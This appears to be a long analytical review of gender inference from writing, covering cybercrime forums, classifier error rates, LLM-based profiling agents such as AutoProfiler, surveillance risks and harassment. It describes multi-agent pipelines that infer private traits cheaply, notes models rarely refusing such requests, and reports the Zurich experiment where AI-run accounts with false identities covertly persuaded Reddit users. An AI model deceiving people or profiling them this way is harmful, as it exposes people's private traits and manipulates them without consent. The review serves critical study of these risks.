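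Technology Decisions' *Cybercrime sets the gender equality bar* says that far more women take part in forum discussions than in the past. The author, who calls the Trend Micro work "our research", supports this with Semrush's estimate that 61% of visitors to one forum, Sinister, were women, but a single measurement can't show a rise. Cyber Daily was more sceptical and called the Semrush method "a little ropey".

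Fuentes's practical advice is better than the numbers. Investigators commonly call an unidentified hacker "he", but Fuentes recommends "they", which Trend Micro's research teams have long used. Using "they" avoids assuming the suspect's gender and reminds investigators that several people may share one account.

Advice not to assume that a suspect is male would be sound even if women were 3% of offenders, because an investigation is about one person. Alla Witte, a 55-year-old mathematics graduate who had also worked as a teacher, wrote code for the ransomware group TrickBot under the name "Max". Sentsova and colleagues report that, in leaked chats, other members spoke openly about her being a woman. An investigator who knew only the name "Max" could easily have been looking for a man.

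The same advice applies to investigators who use a gender analyser. Writing "she" because a website returned "female, 82%" is also an assumption, and the percentage makes that harder to notice.

### Nearly half the darknet

A study of darknet markets, which are black markets reached through anonymising software, produced an even higher share of women. In *Automatic User Profiling in Darknet Markets*, Peersman, Edwards and colleagues (2022) tested their tools more carefully than Trend Micro did. They trained classifiers on texts from the PAN competitions, then tried them on two other sites where users state their gender. One was Goodreads, a book review site, and the other was Pornhub, which they chose because its users are mostly men, as they expected to find on underground forums.

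One study compared two methods. In the first, a classifier labelled each post separately and a second program combined the labels. In the second, a classifier processed all of a user's posts together.

| Accuracy for gender | Post by post | All posts together |
|---|---|---|
| New users in the PAN data | 86.7% | 68.3% |
| Goodreads | 72.3% | 62.0% |
| Pornhub | 49.7% | 65.0% |

The post-by-post classifier was clearly more accurate on familiar data and no better than a coin toss on Pornhub. The other classifier scored 65.0% on Pornhub, but a program that always answered "male" would have been right about three times in four, because men were 76% of the users Peersman and colleagues collected from the site.

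Peersman and colleagues then ran the second classifier on over 2.5 million forum posts by more than 150,000 users, which a researcher had archived from darknet markets between 2013 and 2015. The classifier labelled 47.6% of the users female. Nobody knows the users' real genders, so the researchers could not check the labels.

Peersman and colleagues accept that the classifier is probably not accurate enough to label an individual user in an investigation. They think it could still estimate the proportions of women and men more systematically than surveys based on offenders' self-reports. The correction formula shows how much such estimates depend on the details. In every row of the next table, the classifier's recognition rates for women and men average 65%.

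| Male recall | Female recall | True share of women if 47.6% get the female label |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 75% | 9% |
| 60% | 70% | 25% |
| 65% | 65% | 42% |
| 70% | 60% | 59% |

A shift of five percentage points in each recall figure moves the answer by about 17 points, because the formula divides by the sum of the two recalls minus one. That divisor is close to 1 for an excellent tool but is 0.3 here, so any error in the numerator more than triples.

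A weak classifier also tends to label close to half of users female, whatever the true share. With 65% recall for both groups, it would label 35% of users female on a forum without women and 65% on a forum without men. In the 11 communities with more than 2,000 labelled users, the share labelled female ranged only from 41% to 57%. Women may have made up a similar, large share of every community, but a classifier that detected very little about gender would also produce this pattern.

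The amount of text may have been another problem. Each PAN user in the tests had written at least 15 posts, while a darknet forum user could get a label after one message.

Peersman and colleagues cautiously suggest that women may take a larger part in darknet markets than people assume. They say that finding out would require testing the models on the writing of offenders whom the police have arrested and identified. Until somebody does that, the 47.6% figure mainly reflects how the classifier labels text.

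### Looking for one person

Even when a tool's error rates are known, using it to find one person is a different problem from estimating the share of women in a group. In the earlier example forum, 100 of the 1,000 members are women. An arrested accomplice tells investigators that a woman has been selling stolen card details there. Their tool correctly classifies 80% of women and 80% of men.

The tool labels 260 accounts female, but only 80 of them (31%) belong to women. If the investigators search only those 260, they will miss the other 20 women, and there is a one in five chance that the seller is one of them.

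Investigators can avoid this by using the labels only to decide which accounts to check first. If they check the 260 accounts before the other 740, they will reach the seller after about 230 accounts on average, compared with about 500 in random order. If the accomplice lied and the seller is a man, they will still find him, but after about 530 accounts, roughly 30 more than in random order.

More often, the analyst wants to know the seller's gender. Suppose investigators have five suspects, four men and a woman, who all seem equally likely to have written the seller's posts. The analyst runs the posts through the same tool, which returns the label "female".

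The tool gives that label to 80% of women and 20% of men, so the label is four times as likely if the woman wrote the posts as if any one of the men did. Her chance of being the seller rises from 20% to 50%, and each man's falls to 12.5%. She is now the leading suspect, but if the analyst crosses the men off the list, there is a 50% chance that the seller is one of them.

A less accurate tool would change the estimate much less. Based on uClassify's recall figures from Reddit, a woman is only 1.1 times as likely as a man to be labelled "female". That label would raise the chance that the author is a woman from 20% to about 22%, which is hardly enough to justify acting on it.

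A wrongly shortened list of suspects can also spoil the next step. Investigators who have texts by each suspect may use authorship attribution software, which compares the anonymous text with each suspect's writing and picks the closest match. Wyss and Overdorf (2025), in *(Un)Fair Mistakes on Social Media*, tested whether such software treats groups differently. For gender, they used 6,982 Reddit users who had described themselves as a woman, a man or trans in the tags beside their usernames.

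Wyss and Overdorf found no sign that gender mattered when the real author was among the suspects. The software identified the right author about 80% of the time with four or eight suspects and about 70% with 16, whatever the mix of women and men. Its error rates did not differ significantly between the groups.

They then removed the real author from the list, so the software could only pick an innocent person. It tended to pick someone of the same gender as the real author. The effect was clear with four or eight suspects and weaker with 16. It was about equally strong for women and men, so it doesn't show a bias against either. But when the culprit is a woman whom the police haven't thought of, the software is more likely to pick an innocent woman on the list than an innocent man.

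Wyss and Overdorf did not study what happens when investigators use a gender guess to draw up the list of suspects. If the seller is one of the four men and the analyst has already dropped them because of that guess, the software can only choose from people who didn't write the posts. With one woman left, it will choose her. The writing-style match may then look like independent confirmation of the gender guess, even though it follows directly from that guess.

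The researchers tested long-standing Reddit members who had each written at least 6,280 words of English, and assumed that nobody was disguising their style. Criminals on a forum are less likely to meet these conditions, so the real error rates could well be higher.

### What forensic linguists ask for

Forensic linguists treat inferring a writer's gender as a separate task from identifying the writer. Grant, in *Approaching questions in forensic authorship analysis*, separates the question "What kind of person wrote the text?" from how a disputed text relates to comparison texts. On the website Forensic Linguistics Intelligence, a practitioner accepts profiles of age, gender and occupation but rejects any attempt to infer a writer's psychology.

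Somebody has to show that a method works, whatever question it is used to answer. Grant explains why this is difficult in *The Idea of Progress in Forensic Authorship Analysis*. A forensic conclusion is about a past event that nobody can observe, so analysts have to test their methods on cases where they know the answer, and those cases have to be as similar as possible to the real one. Grant compares this to weather models, which may work well today but be wrong about the Middle Ages because the climate was different.

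By this standard, the gender tools have hardly been tested on hacking forums. Tests on blogs, or on ten women, don't establish how accurate the tools are on posts by men and women on XSS. Nini raises the same objection to computational profiling in general.

Courts have accepted untested methods before. Grant describes CUSUM, a 1991 technique that its inventor presented as a way to spot where a second author had inserted words into a text. The analyst plotted two quantities sentence by sentence, usually sentence length and the number of two- and three-letter words, and looked for places where the lines diverged. British and Irish defence lawyers used it successfully in several cases to argue that police had added to confessions. It helped convince the Court of Appeal in London of at least one wrongful conviction.

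Between 1992 and 1994, five published studies found serious faults in CUSUM. Researchers could easily make it misattribute texts, and when they replaced the visual comparison with statistical tests, the effect disappeared.

The reaction then went too far. By 1998, official guidance told prosecutors in England and Wales that linguistic evidence of authorship was unreliable, that they should not use it, and that they should attack it vigorously if the defence did. The guidance covered every method, including the sound ones. Prosecutors did not narrow it to CUSUM until they were preparing the 2005 case against the terrorist Dhiren Barot, when Grant and a colleague pointed out that it could undermine the prosecution's own evidence.

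In the Barot case in 2004, the police told Grant that they had arrested a high-value terrorist and would have to release him within 40 hours unless someone could prove he had written a document. Grant now believes the analysis was compromised before it started. Forensic scientists have become more worried about contextual bias, the influence of such background information on an analyst's judgement. A gender label could have the same effect if the analyst sees "female, 82%" before reading the posts.

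All these disputes were about who wrote a text. A gender profile would be even less useful at a trial, because the court already knows the defendant's gender and half the population shares it. The tool in the five-suspect example would make a woman four times as likely as a man to be the author, and that is far too weak as evidence to identify anyone. If gender profiling has a place in police work, it is earlier, when investigators decide whom to look at first.

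### A warning and its source

Jaiswal and colleagues warn that if cybercrime investigators adopt gender analysers, the tools will mislabel most non-binary people and may expose them to "unnecessary harassment". They link the risk of harassment to a recent surge in cybercrime by women, presumably reasoning that investigators looking for more women will take an interest in people the tools wrongly label female.

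They cite the Trend Micro study for the surge, but it doesn't report one. The increase Fuentes describes is in the world's female prison population, which grew by more than half from the turn of the century to 2017, while the male prison population grew by about a fifth. Those figures cover every kind of crime, and more prisoners doesn't necessarily mean more offences. The study's main evidence about women in cybercrime is the share of women on the forums, which it measured only once.

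The share of women among forum writers comes from Gender Analyzer V5, which Jaiswal and colleagues had found unreliable in their audit. They cite the study that produced this figure to support their warning about unreliable tools, apparently without noticing that it relied on one. If the tool made the same mistakes on the forums as in the audit, they had good reason to distrust the figure.

The rest of the argument is also uncertain. A "female" label would not obviously attract the attention of investigators who expect hackers to be men, and might even make them less interested. uClassify's labels also would not single out non-binary people, since on Reddit it labelled most men female too.

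A more direct danger is that investigators use a tool with only two gender labels to rule out suspects, since such a tool always misclassifies non-binary people. Suppose a non-binary forum member who presents as a woman commits fraud, the tool returns "male", and the police check only men. They will miss the culprit and may question an innocent man instead. This risk exists whether or not cybercrime by women surges.

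Any harm here depends on investigators using gender guesses, and there is little evidence that they do. Jaiswal and colleagues say that a gender guess can narrow down the suspects in a cybercrime case, but they cite another machine-learning paper on gender prediction for this, not a police force.

None of these studies documents a case in which a gender guess misdirected an investigation. Fuentes writes that gender bias can severely undermine an investigation and lists several women whom police have charged with cybercrimes, but doesn't say that police wrongly looked for a man in any of their cases. The linguists' inference in the Unabomber case was correct.

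Such a mistake could easily have happened without anyone outside the police knowing. Investigators rarely publish their false leads, and a person questioned because of a gender label, or a culprit overlooked because of one, would have no way to find out. For now, researchers have measured the tools' errors but have only warned that these errors could misdirect an investigation.

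## When the guess is right: profiling and surveillance

An error-free gender inference tool would not lead investigators to the wrong people, but it would reveal to them the gender of every forum member who had chosen to keep it private. A model that recognises 90% of comments by non-binary people, like the one Jaiswal and colleagues retrained, can help its operator find those who write under a pseudonym to hide their gender from family or officials.

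### What better accuracy changes

Suppose a site has 100,000 users, and 3.1% of them are non-binary, as in the survey of X users. Somebody wants a list of these 3,100 people and can choose between three tools. Two of them recognise 90% of non-binary users and differ only in how often they wrongly apply the label to everyone else. (I have invented those error rates.)

| Tool | Non-binary users it finds | Other users it labels non-binary | Share of the list who are non-binary |
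|---|---|---|---|
| Male and female labels only | 0 | 0 | no list |
| Third label, wrong about 5% of other users | 2,790 | 4,845 | 37% |
| Third label, wrong about 1% of other users | 2,790 | 969 | 74% |

The best tool wrongly labels nearly 3,900 fewer people than the middle one. It doesn't help the 2,790 non-binary people on the list, and it makes the label harder for them to deny. Someone on the middle tool's list, where only 37% of people are non-binary, can plausibly deny the label, but a denial is much less believable on the best tool's list, where 74% are.

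The middle tool is already useful to someone searching for non-binary people, who would have to check 7,635 accounts instead of 100,000.

Where people are punished for being labelled non-binary, a wrong label is dangerous too. The middle tool puts 4,845 people at risk who are not non-binary. The more accurate tool endangers fewer people in total, but the people it helps are those who would otherwise be wrongly labelled.

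A tool that labels writers only as women or men can also expose transgender women and men, if its operator has a record of their sex. Suppose an organisation holds 100,000 people's messages and their sex as recorded at birth, and searches for people whose writing doesn't match the record. If 700 of the 100,000 are transgender women and men, and the tool matches people's gender identity 90% of the time, it will flag 630 transgender people and 9,930 cisgender people, so only 6% of those flagged are transgender. At 99% accuracy it will flag 693 transgender people and 993 cisgender people, and the share rises to 41%. Errors currently protect transgender people by making such a search nearly useless, and better accuracy would remove that protection.

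This calculation does not describe a documented case, and it assumes that the tool classifies transgender people's writing as accurately as everyone else's, which nobody has measured.

### From a few comments to a profile

Before LLMs, profiling strangers from their writing required either labelled training data for each trait or a patient human reader. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab et al., 2023) showed that an off-the-shelf LLM could replace both.

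"Beyond Memorization: Violating Privacy via Inference with Large Language Models" tested nine LLMs on 5,814 comments from 520 public Reddit profiles, dating from 2012 to early 2016. The researchers first spent about 112 hours reading the comments and recording what they could infer about eight traits, including sex, age, income and location. They then gave the LLMs the comments without the subreddit names and asked for guesses with reasons. GPT-4 did best, getting 85.5% of all the traits right on its first guess and 97.8% for sex alone.

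The clues can be very small. In one example from this line of research, the writer of a post complains about waiting for a "hook turn" and about the price of "34d", and remembers watching *Twin Peaks* after school. The model infers that the writer is a woman of 45 to 50 in Melbourne, a city known for hook turns. A human reader with time and a search engine could do the same.

The researchers were at least fairly certain of the writer's sex in only 279 of the 520 profiles, and they tested the models on those. GPT-4's 97.8% accuracy therefore amounts to about six mistakes, and its accuracy on the other 241 profiles is unknown. The researchers rated 226 of the 279 in the two easiest levels of difficulty. They also based the labels on their own reading of the profiles, not on the users' statements, so the figure measures how often GPT-4 agreed with careful human readers about perceived gender.

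A separate test by Staab and colleagues is probably a better guide. They gave GPT-4 100 tweets by each of 1,900 authors from a PAN competition, and it correctly identified the gender of 90.2% of them. The best competition entry, a program trained for the task, had managed 82.2% on similar data.

They estimate that GPT-4 did the profiling at a hundredth of the cost of human readers and 240 times as fast, which would cut the 112 hours to about half an hour. Much of the speed comes from running many copies of the model at once, as someone profiling a whole site would do. For a single profile, GPT-4 took 5 to 20 seconds and a person took a few minutes. The models rarely refused the requests, and those from OpenAI and Meta never did.

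### Automated profilers

Later researchers automated the whole process, including finding the posts. In *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) built AutoProfiler, a system of four LLM agents. One plans the work, and another downloads a user's posts, ten at a time. A third extracts personal details and records its evidence and a confidence score from 1 to 5 for each. The fourth removes duplicates and contradictions. The agents repeat this until no posts are left.

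AutoProfiler, using GPT-4, took about 30 seconds and $0.59 to profile a Twitter user, compared with roughly an hour for a person. At that price, profiling 100,000 accounts would cost $59,000, while a person working full time would need about 50 years to do it.

The table shows results for sex separately from two other traits. All the figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | Sex | Age | Income |
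|---|---|---|---|
| Staab and colleagues, GPT-4, real Reddit comments | 97.8 | 78.3 | 62.5 |
| Du and colleagues, GPT-5, invented users | 95.7 | 84.8 | 78.9 |
| Du and colleagues, Llama 3, invented users | 84.7 | 75.0 | 50.0 |
| Khan and colleagues, GPT-4o, real Reddit histories | 88.5 | 80.8 | not tested |

Some of the gap between the columns arises because sex usually has only two possible answers, so a random guess is right half the time, while the other traits have more possible answers and are harder to guess by chance.

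The invented users come from SynthPAI, a benchmark in which LLM agents play fictional people and write their comments. These users may be unusually easy to profile, because an LLM told to write as a woman will probably draw on the same associations that another LLM uses to recognise one. The Llama 3 result matters because anyone can run that model on their own computer, where no company can refuse the request or notice it.

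*GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the most informative of these tests. The researchers used 93,591 comments from the Reddit histories of 208 people, took each person's sex from the tags that users add beside their own names, and removed comments that stated it directly. Their system, which first turns a person's posts into a network of linked facts, correctly identified the sex of 88.5% of them. Giving GPT-4o the posts directly, as Staab and colleagues had done, worked better, at 93.8%, although it failed on seven users whose histories were too long. AutoProfiler scored 64.4% because it finished only 144 of the 208 histories.

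The 88.5% and 93.8% figures are well above Llama's 76% on ChatGPT histories. Reddit users' choice of communities may reveal more than questions to a chatbot do, and GPT-4o is a different model. The results for sex also combine women and men, so they could hide a gap like the one in the ChatGPT study, where the model missed half of the women.

Khan and colleagues also traced which posts each guess depended on. For sex, the median was 3.1% of a person's posts. A model given only the posts it had cited for age and sex got 51.9% of the answers right, compared with 7.5% when given the same number of random posts. So a person may write hundreds of comments that reveal very little and give the answer away in about a dozen others, without knowing which ones.

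### How gender helps to identify someone

A gender guess can also help identify the person behind an account. Du and colleagues tested this on the ten of 250 Reddit users whose profiles looked easiest to identify. They entered the inferred traits into the search filters of LinkedIn, where people list their jobs under their real names, and found fewer than five candidates for each user. For one user, location, occupation, education and gender were enough to leave a single candidate, whose age and language also matched. The profile that AutoProfiler had built for that user also included marital status and a past family trauma.

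The published account gives no sign that anyone checked the match with the user, and the ten were the most exposed people in the sample. The example shows that this can happen but not how often it would.

A correct male or female label narrows such a search only a little, but a correct non-binary label narrows it far more because the group is so small. Suppose the other traits leave 200 teachers in one city. If the writer is a woman, perhaps 100 or 150 remain. If the writer is non-binary, and 3.1% of the teachers are, about six remain. The searcher still needs another source that shows which teachers are non-binary, such as the pronouns on their profiles.

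In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave LLM agents a person's name and affiliation and let them search public sources for everything else. The agents built profiles with over 90% factual accuracy in under ten minutes, for less than $3 each. The accuracy figure covers all kinds of facts and isn't broken down by type, so there is no separate figure for gender.

Someone could combine the two methods to get from anonymous posts to a name, and from the name to other details of the person's life. Neither team did this from start to finish. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, argue that such tools let anyone carry out surveillance, and that researchers have mostly focused on other problems. Of the 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from 2016 to 2025 that they examined, fewer than 8% dealt with inferring traits, compiling scattered facts or leaks through AI agents,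 while 92% dealt mainly with models memorising training data and with cryptographic protection.

### People who never agreed

Most of the people in these studies did not volunteer. Researchers generally treat public posts, such as those on Reddit, as available for study. *SPARC* (2026), a paper on inferring traits from transcribed speech, describes a dataset called RedDust that labels more than 300,000 Reddit users with gender, age, profession, hobbies and family status. The labels came from the users' own statements, not from gender inference, but someone who mentioned being a mother in one thread had not agreed to be labeled as one in a dataset.

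The clearest case of researchers acting on inferred traits is a University of Zurich experiment on r/changemyview, a subreddit with almost four million members where people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers used AI-run accounts to reply to 1,061 posts without telling anyone.

*Can AI Change Your View?*, the researchers' draft report, describes a pipeline that assigned each post at random to one of three treatments. In one, an LLM read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. Other LLMs used those guesses to write 16 possible replies, and another LLM chose one in a knockout tournament. A researcher reviewed the reply before an account posted it. If the three groups were about the same size, the researchers profiled roughly 350 people this way.

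According to *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the profiles hardly helped. The researchers excluded posts that had since been deleted, which left 478.

| Reply written by | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| LLM with the poster's inferred traits | 18.0% |
| LLM with only the post | 16.8% |
| LLM trained on earlier successful replies | 9.0% |
| Human members | 2.7% |

With about 160 posts in each group, the first two rows differ by about two posts, which could easily be chance. The draft doesn't report how often the guesses were right, or test gender separately from the other traits. So the experiment shows that researchers profiled people without their consent, but it gives no evidence that knowing someone's gender makes an LLM more persuasive.

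The subreddit's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), much of the anger was about the accounts' false identities, which included a rape survivor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers said disclosing the use of AI would have made the study unfeasible, and apologised for breaking the subreddit's rules. A university ethics commission gave the lead researcher a formal warning, but the university defended publication, saying the risks were minimal and the insights important.

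The profiling got less attention, although 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reported that a separate AI had mined people's posting histories. Members could later look up the false accounts and see whether one had replied to them, but the inferred profiles never appeared on the site.

An earlier study, *Gender classification for web forums* (Zhang, Dang and Chen, 2011), took place in a more sensitive setting. It trained a program to tell women from men on an Islamic women's political forum where men also posted. Some of the program's features described writing style, and others described what people wrote about. The program did significantly better with both kinds than with style alone, and women and men had significantly different topics of interest.

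The US National Science Foundation supported the work through a grant for building a "Dark Web" research collection. In Chen's research, that term means websites used by extremists and terrorists, not the darknet markets that Peersman and colleagues studied. The grant shows that the forum's members had become part of a collection built with security research in mind. It is not evidence that police or intelligence services commissioned the classifier, since the funder is a civilian science agency.

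Zhang and colleagues present the classifier as a way to study how women and men take part in online discussion. The same program could identify women who had joined a political debate under gender-neutral names. Nobody has documented such a use.

### Reading messages for the state

Police have used private messages against LGBT people without automated gender inference. *Digital Crime Scenes* (2022), by Afsaneh Rigot, describes prosecutions in Egypt, Lebanon and Tunisia in which chats, photos and dating apps that police found on people's phones were used as evidence against them. Transgender women were among those targeted. Officers read gender, among other things, into the messages, but the charges generally concerned sexual conduct or public morals.

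People made these inferences. In Arabic they may need little text, because friends who address someone as a woman use feminine verb forms. An officer who knows the owner's recorded sex can notice the mismatch in a single line.

Software would mainly let police search more phones, because an LLM can work through all of them and an officer can't. Even if each phone took ten times as long as AutoProfiler took on a Twitter account, one copy of the system would get through 1,000 phones in under four days. Police could use such a system this way, and Rigot's cases are evidence of why they might want to.

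A state could also infer gender from conversations with chatbots, which often contain more private material than public posts. Mireshghallah and Li describe how a US court ordered OpenAI in May 2025 to preserve its consumer users' chats, including deleted ones, because of a lawsuit by the *New York Times*. The order had nothing to do with gender, but it shows that chats can be kept after a user deletes them. The study of ChatGPT histories shows that an LLM can infer gender from such chats about three times in four, so somebody else could make the inference later even if OpenAI never did.

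In early 2025 the intelligence office of the US Department of Homeland Security weakened a rule that protected people from this kind of attention. It removed sexual orientation and gender identity from the list of characteristics that staff may not use as the sole basis for gathering intelligence. An analyst who singled people out for their gender identity would no longer break that rule, though constitutional limits still apply. The change includes no instruction to look for transgender people and doesn't mention software that infers gender.

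US agencies also buy software that collects and analyses social-media posts. Adding gender inference to such a tool would now cost very little, but a contract for one isn't evidence that an agency has used it to infer anyone's gender. The documented cases in Egypt, Lebanon and Tunisia involve human readers, and the US rule change concerns what human analysts may do, so automated profiling of this kind remains a potential harm.

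### How people judge guesses about themselves

People don't object to every correct inference. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, built a tool that takes someone's exported ChatGPT history, infers things the person never stated, and shows the messages behind each inference. They asked 18 regular ChatGPT users in the US to rate a total of 215 inferences about themselves, such as their identity, habits, relationships and goals.

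The average comfort rating was 4.0 out of 5, and participants reported more interest than distress. Still, 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference.

Participants were uncomfortable with 22 of the roughly 34 inferences they considered inaccurate (about two thirds) and 15 of the 166 they considered accurate (about one in eleven). On these numbers, a wrong inference is much more likely to upset someone than a correct one. But most inferences were correct, so the number that made participants uncomfortable was not far apart for the two groups.

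One of the accurate but unwelcome inferences came from a participant's legal records and concerned gender identity. The participant called it "a little bit of a violation" and mentioned the political climate. Others objected to the tool having information about unpublished research, or about their family when they used ChatGPT mostly for work.

Participants were also less comfortable with intrusive inferences that surprised them, giving these an average comfort rating of 1.74, compared with 3.17 for intrusive inferences they could have expected. Fifteen of the 18 raised concerns about how the system could have worked something out. Gender inferred from style or topic is likely to be surprising, because few writers know what their choice of words suggests.

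Who would use an inference made a large difference too.

| Who would use the inference | Average comfort (out of 5) |
|---|---|
| The AI company, to improve conversations | 3.75 |
| Advertisers, to target ads | 2.58 |
| Other companies' tools, to act for the user | 2.34 |

Participants reasoned that they had chosen to deal with the AI company and got something in return, which was not true of the others. That may be why they seem more relaxed than the X users in the earlier survey, most of whom objected to the platform guessing their gender. The X users were also judging a guess used mainly for advertising.

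The sample was small and very familiar with AI, and everyone in it had agreed to share their chats, so people with the most to lose from exposure were probably less likely to take part. The inferences came from the researchers' own tool, so they don't show what OpenAI infers about its users. Monteiro and colleagues asked how comfortable participants would be with each of the three recipients in the table having the inference. They did not ask about the police or a government, which the participant who mentioned the political climate had most reason to worry about.

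## How gender guesses can feed harassment

In 2019 a member of Exploit, a Russian-language cybercrime forum, started a thread wishing women a happy International Women's Day, and two members replied "thank you". Another member wrote that the interesting question was why they had, and someone else commented that the forum clearly knew nothing about them. Security Magazine's *Breaking down the politics of gender and nationality on cybercriminal forums* (2020) describes the exchange in its report of research by the security company Digital Shadows, but does not report what happened to the two members afterwards.

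The forum members inferred gender from two words, without software. Such a guess becomes harassment only if somebody passes the label on or acts on it, by abusing the person, shutting them out or doxing them (publishing their identity or private details so that others can reach them). Researchers have measured how often software gets the label right, and there is good evidence of what some people do to women and transgender people once they have identified them. But there seems to be no published case in which harassers chose a victim because a program had inferred the person's gender from their writing.

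### What women and men report

Men report online abuse about as often as women do, but the kinds of abuse differ. The first four rows of the table come from a 2021 Pew Research Center survey of US adults, as summarised in the review *Sexual Violence in Virtual Reality*. The last two come from a survey of video game players cited in *A Metasynthesis on Perceptions of Sexism Among Video Game Players* (Denia Mondéjar, Pérez-Martínez and Vives-Cases, 2026).

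| Experience | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Any online harassment | 38% | 43% |
| Sexual harassment online | 16% | 5% |
| Sexual harassment online, under 35 | 33% | 11% |
| Stalking online | 13% | 9% |
| Any abuse while playing online | 58% | 62% |
| Exclusion from a game because of gender | 27% | 14% |

A "female" label therefore probably affects the kind of abuse someone gets more than whether they get any. However, according to *Divided by discipline?*, a 2025 review of research on online sexism, identifying as a woman online can significantly raise the risk of harassment. A program's label might have the same effect for someone who never mentioned her gender, but nobody has tested that.

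The figures also reflect the precautions women already take. Surveys of players suggest that many hide their gender, so the rates would presumably be higher if everyone knew they were women.

### Women on a hacking forum

The most detailed study of how people on a cybercrime forum talk about women is *Exploring Masculinities and Perceptions of Gender in Online Cybercrime Subcultures*, by Bada, Chua and colleagues at the University of Cambridge. They studied an English-language forum with over 3 million members, most of them interested in crimes that take little technical skill. They searched it for posts containing "girl", "woman", "female" or "gender", singular or plural, and removed spam, which left 491,361 posts from 2007 to 2019.

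Software counted common word pairs and grouped the posts by topic. Two researchers also read 660 randomly chosen posts and sorted them by theme, revising their categories as they went.

Most of the posts studied came from men who wanted help hacking a woman's account, usually a girlfriend's or an ex-girlfriend's. Many newcomers had apparently joined for this purpose. More experienced members looked down on them, more for their lack of skill than for the stalking, and one complained of meeting the ten-millionth person who only wanted to get into his girlfriend's Myspace.

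Members also discussed doxing. One topic the software found was gathering information about a target, usually a woman, and one member boasted of having found "enough information to steal this girl's identity". Other posts described blackmail with webcam screenshots. A few members objected to the way others talked about women.

Bada and colleagues conclude that misogyny may be an even more important route into low-level cybercrime than online gaming, which police prevention programmes have concentrated on. The evidence is weaker than the size of the archive suggests. The researchers searched for words like "girl", which will turn up posts about girlfriends, and they say their findings need not reflect the whole forum. Of the 660 posts they read, 360 came from 2007 and 2008. They also found that posts from 2008 onwards focused more on relationship advice, so the men who came to hack their partners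 may have been more typical of the forum's early years.

For gender inference, the more important limit is that these men already knew their victims, so they didn't need a tool to guess their gender. The study shows what some people do once they have a target, and where they go for help, but not how they might pick a stranger.

It suggests why a "female" label could attract attackers. Members assumed that women knew little about computers and would not notice an intrusion, so a member who sees the label on an unfamiliar account may take its owner for an easy victim.

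The label would often be wrong on such a forum, partly because of software errors and partly because some men there pose as women. Some use stolen photos to cheat men who think they are paying for an online sexual encounter. Others pretended to be girls because they expected more help that way. A tool that picked out accounts that write like women would also flag some of these men.

### Women who write as men

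Some women on cybercrime forums avoid harassment by presenting themselves as men. The former hacker interviewed by Sentsova and colleagues did so partly for self-protection, and described the field as "a man's world" in which she rarely met another woman. Digital Shadows found forum users saying that any women on the forums pretend to be male to avoid unwanted attention. This is only what other members believe, but it is consistent with her account.

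In a survey by the research company Reach3, 59% of women who play games online said they hide their gender to avoid harassment, according to Axios' *Women hide who they are when they game online* (2021). PinkNews' *Worrying survey finds 59% of women hide gender when gaming* (2021) reports that the survey covered 900 women in several countries, and that many of those who hide their gender use a non-gendered identity or play as men. Others stay off voice chat. Denia Mondéjar and colleagues cite an earlier review in which hiding one's gender was the most common way women dealt with sexism in games.

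These sources show that women hide their gender, but not that doing so protects them from harassment. The closest thing to a test is an anecdote in *Navigating the feminine in massively multiplayer online games*, a 2013 study of World of Warcraft players. Two women were playing as female characters when four men followed them and offered one woman game money to undress her character and dance. The women made male characters instead and had no further trouble.

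Being taken for a woman can also have advantages. *Why Do Women Pretend to Be Men?* (2022) cites research on men who play female characters in the hope of politer treatment or more game money. But these men usually want a benefit, while many women who play as men are trying to avoid abuse.

A male name or character protects a woman only as long as other people judge her gender by it. Gender inference uses her writing instead. The research on Reddit histories showed that a program needs only a few slips, so she has to avoid giving herself away in any post.

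Fuentes argues that gender matters less on underground forums because members are anonymous and value one another for skill and experience. If that is right, a tool that labelled every account by gender would remove some of the anonymity that this equality depends on.

Women are probably harder to identify with current tools than this suggests, since Llama misclassified nearly half of the women in the ChatGPT study as men. Text inference also matters less in games, where women mostly hide their voices and characters and a typed message may disappear when the match ends. The danger is greatest on forums and social networks that keep everything people write.

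Some women now change their writing, though not for safety. In late 2025, women on LinkedIn began posing as men to see whether more people would see their posts. The Washington Post's *Why women on LinkedIn are masquerading as men* describes one who asked a chatbot to make her text more "male coded". The chatbot removed words like "communicator" and added language about "driving ethical growth". According to Fortune (2025), another woman changed her name for 24 hours, and views of her posts rose by 818% compared with the previous seven days. One account over one day proves little about LinkedIn, but the experiments show how easily people can now use software to make their text sound like another gender.

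### Claiming to detect transgender people

"Transvestigators" claim to detect that celebrities are secretly transgender. They circle jaws and shoulders in photographs, analyse how people walk, and lay drawings of skulls over faces. *You Can Always Tell* (Brewer, 2025) describes Facebook groups with more than 17,000 members that share such material. Most of the celebrities they accuse are cisgender. *Unhinged ‘Transvestigators’ Think They're the Only Cis People Left* (Schollmeyer, 2022) suggests that people who accept the theory eventually turn on anyone.

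Transvestigation relies on supposed physical evidence, such as the shape of a celebrity's jaw in red-carpet photographs. Writing contains no such evidence, and pseudonymous posters don't have a celebrity's public photographs. Transvestigation therefore doesn't show that people use text tools to hunt for transgender writers.

Their reasoning would apply easily to writing, though. Transvestigators believe that everyone has marks of their "real" sex that can't be disguised and that an expert can read. Someone who believes that about bones could believe it about pronouns and articles, and a gender analyser would give them a percentage to quote. The mistakes would also mostly affect cisgender people, as in the earlier example of a search for writers whose style didn't match their recorded sex.

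Brewer also tested how such claims affect readers. In an online experiment, 667 people in the US answered questions about their attitudes and, a month later, saw one of six invented social media posts. Each post showed a cisgender female celebrity, either a white reality television star or a Black talk show host. One version had a neutral caption, and another claimed that forensics proved she was a man. The third made the same claim and showed a skull drawn over her face.

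Compared with the neutral caption, the written claim alone made attitudes towards both transgender men and transgender women more negative, by just under 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. Views on transgender policy didn't change. The version with the skull produced no clear change in attitudes, which is odd if pictures are what make these claims persuasive.

Overall, neither version made participants more likely to believe that the celebrity was transgender. In Brewer's model, however, the false claims made no clear difference for the white celebrity but roughly tripled the odds that participants believed the Black celebrity was transgender, from a lower starting point.

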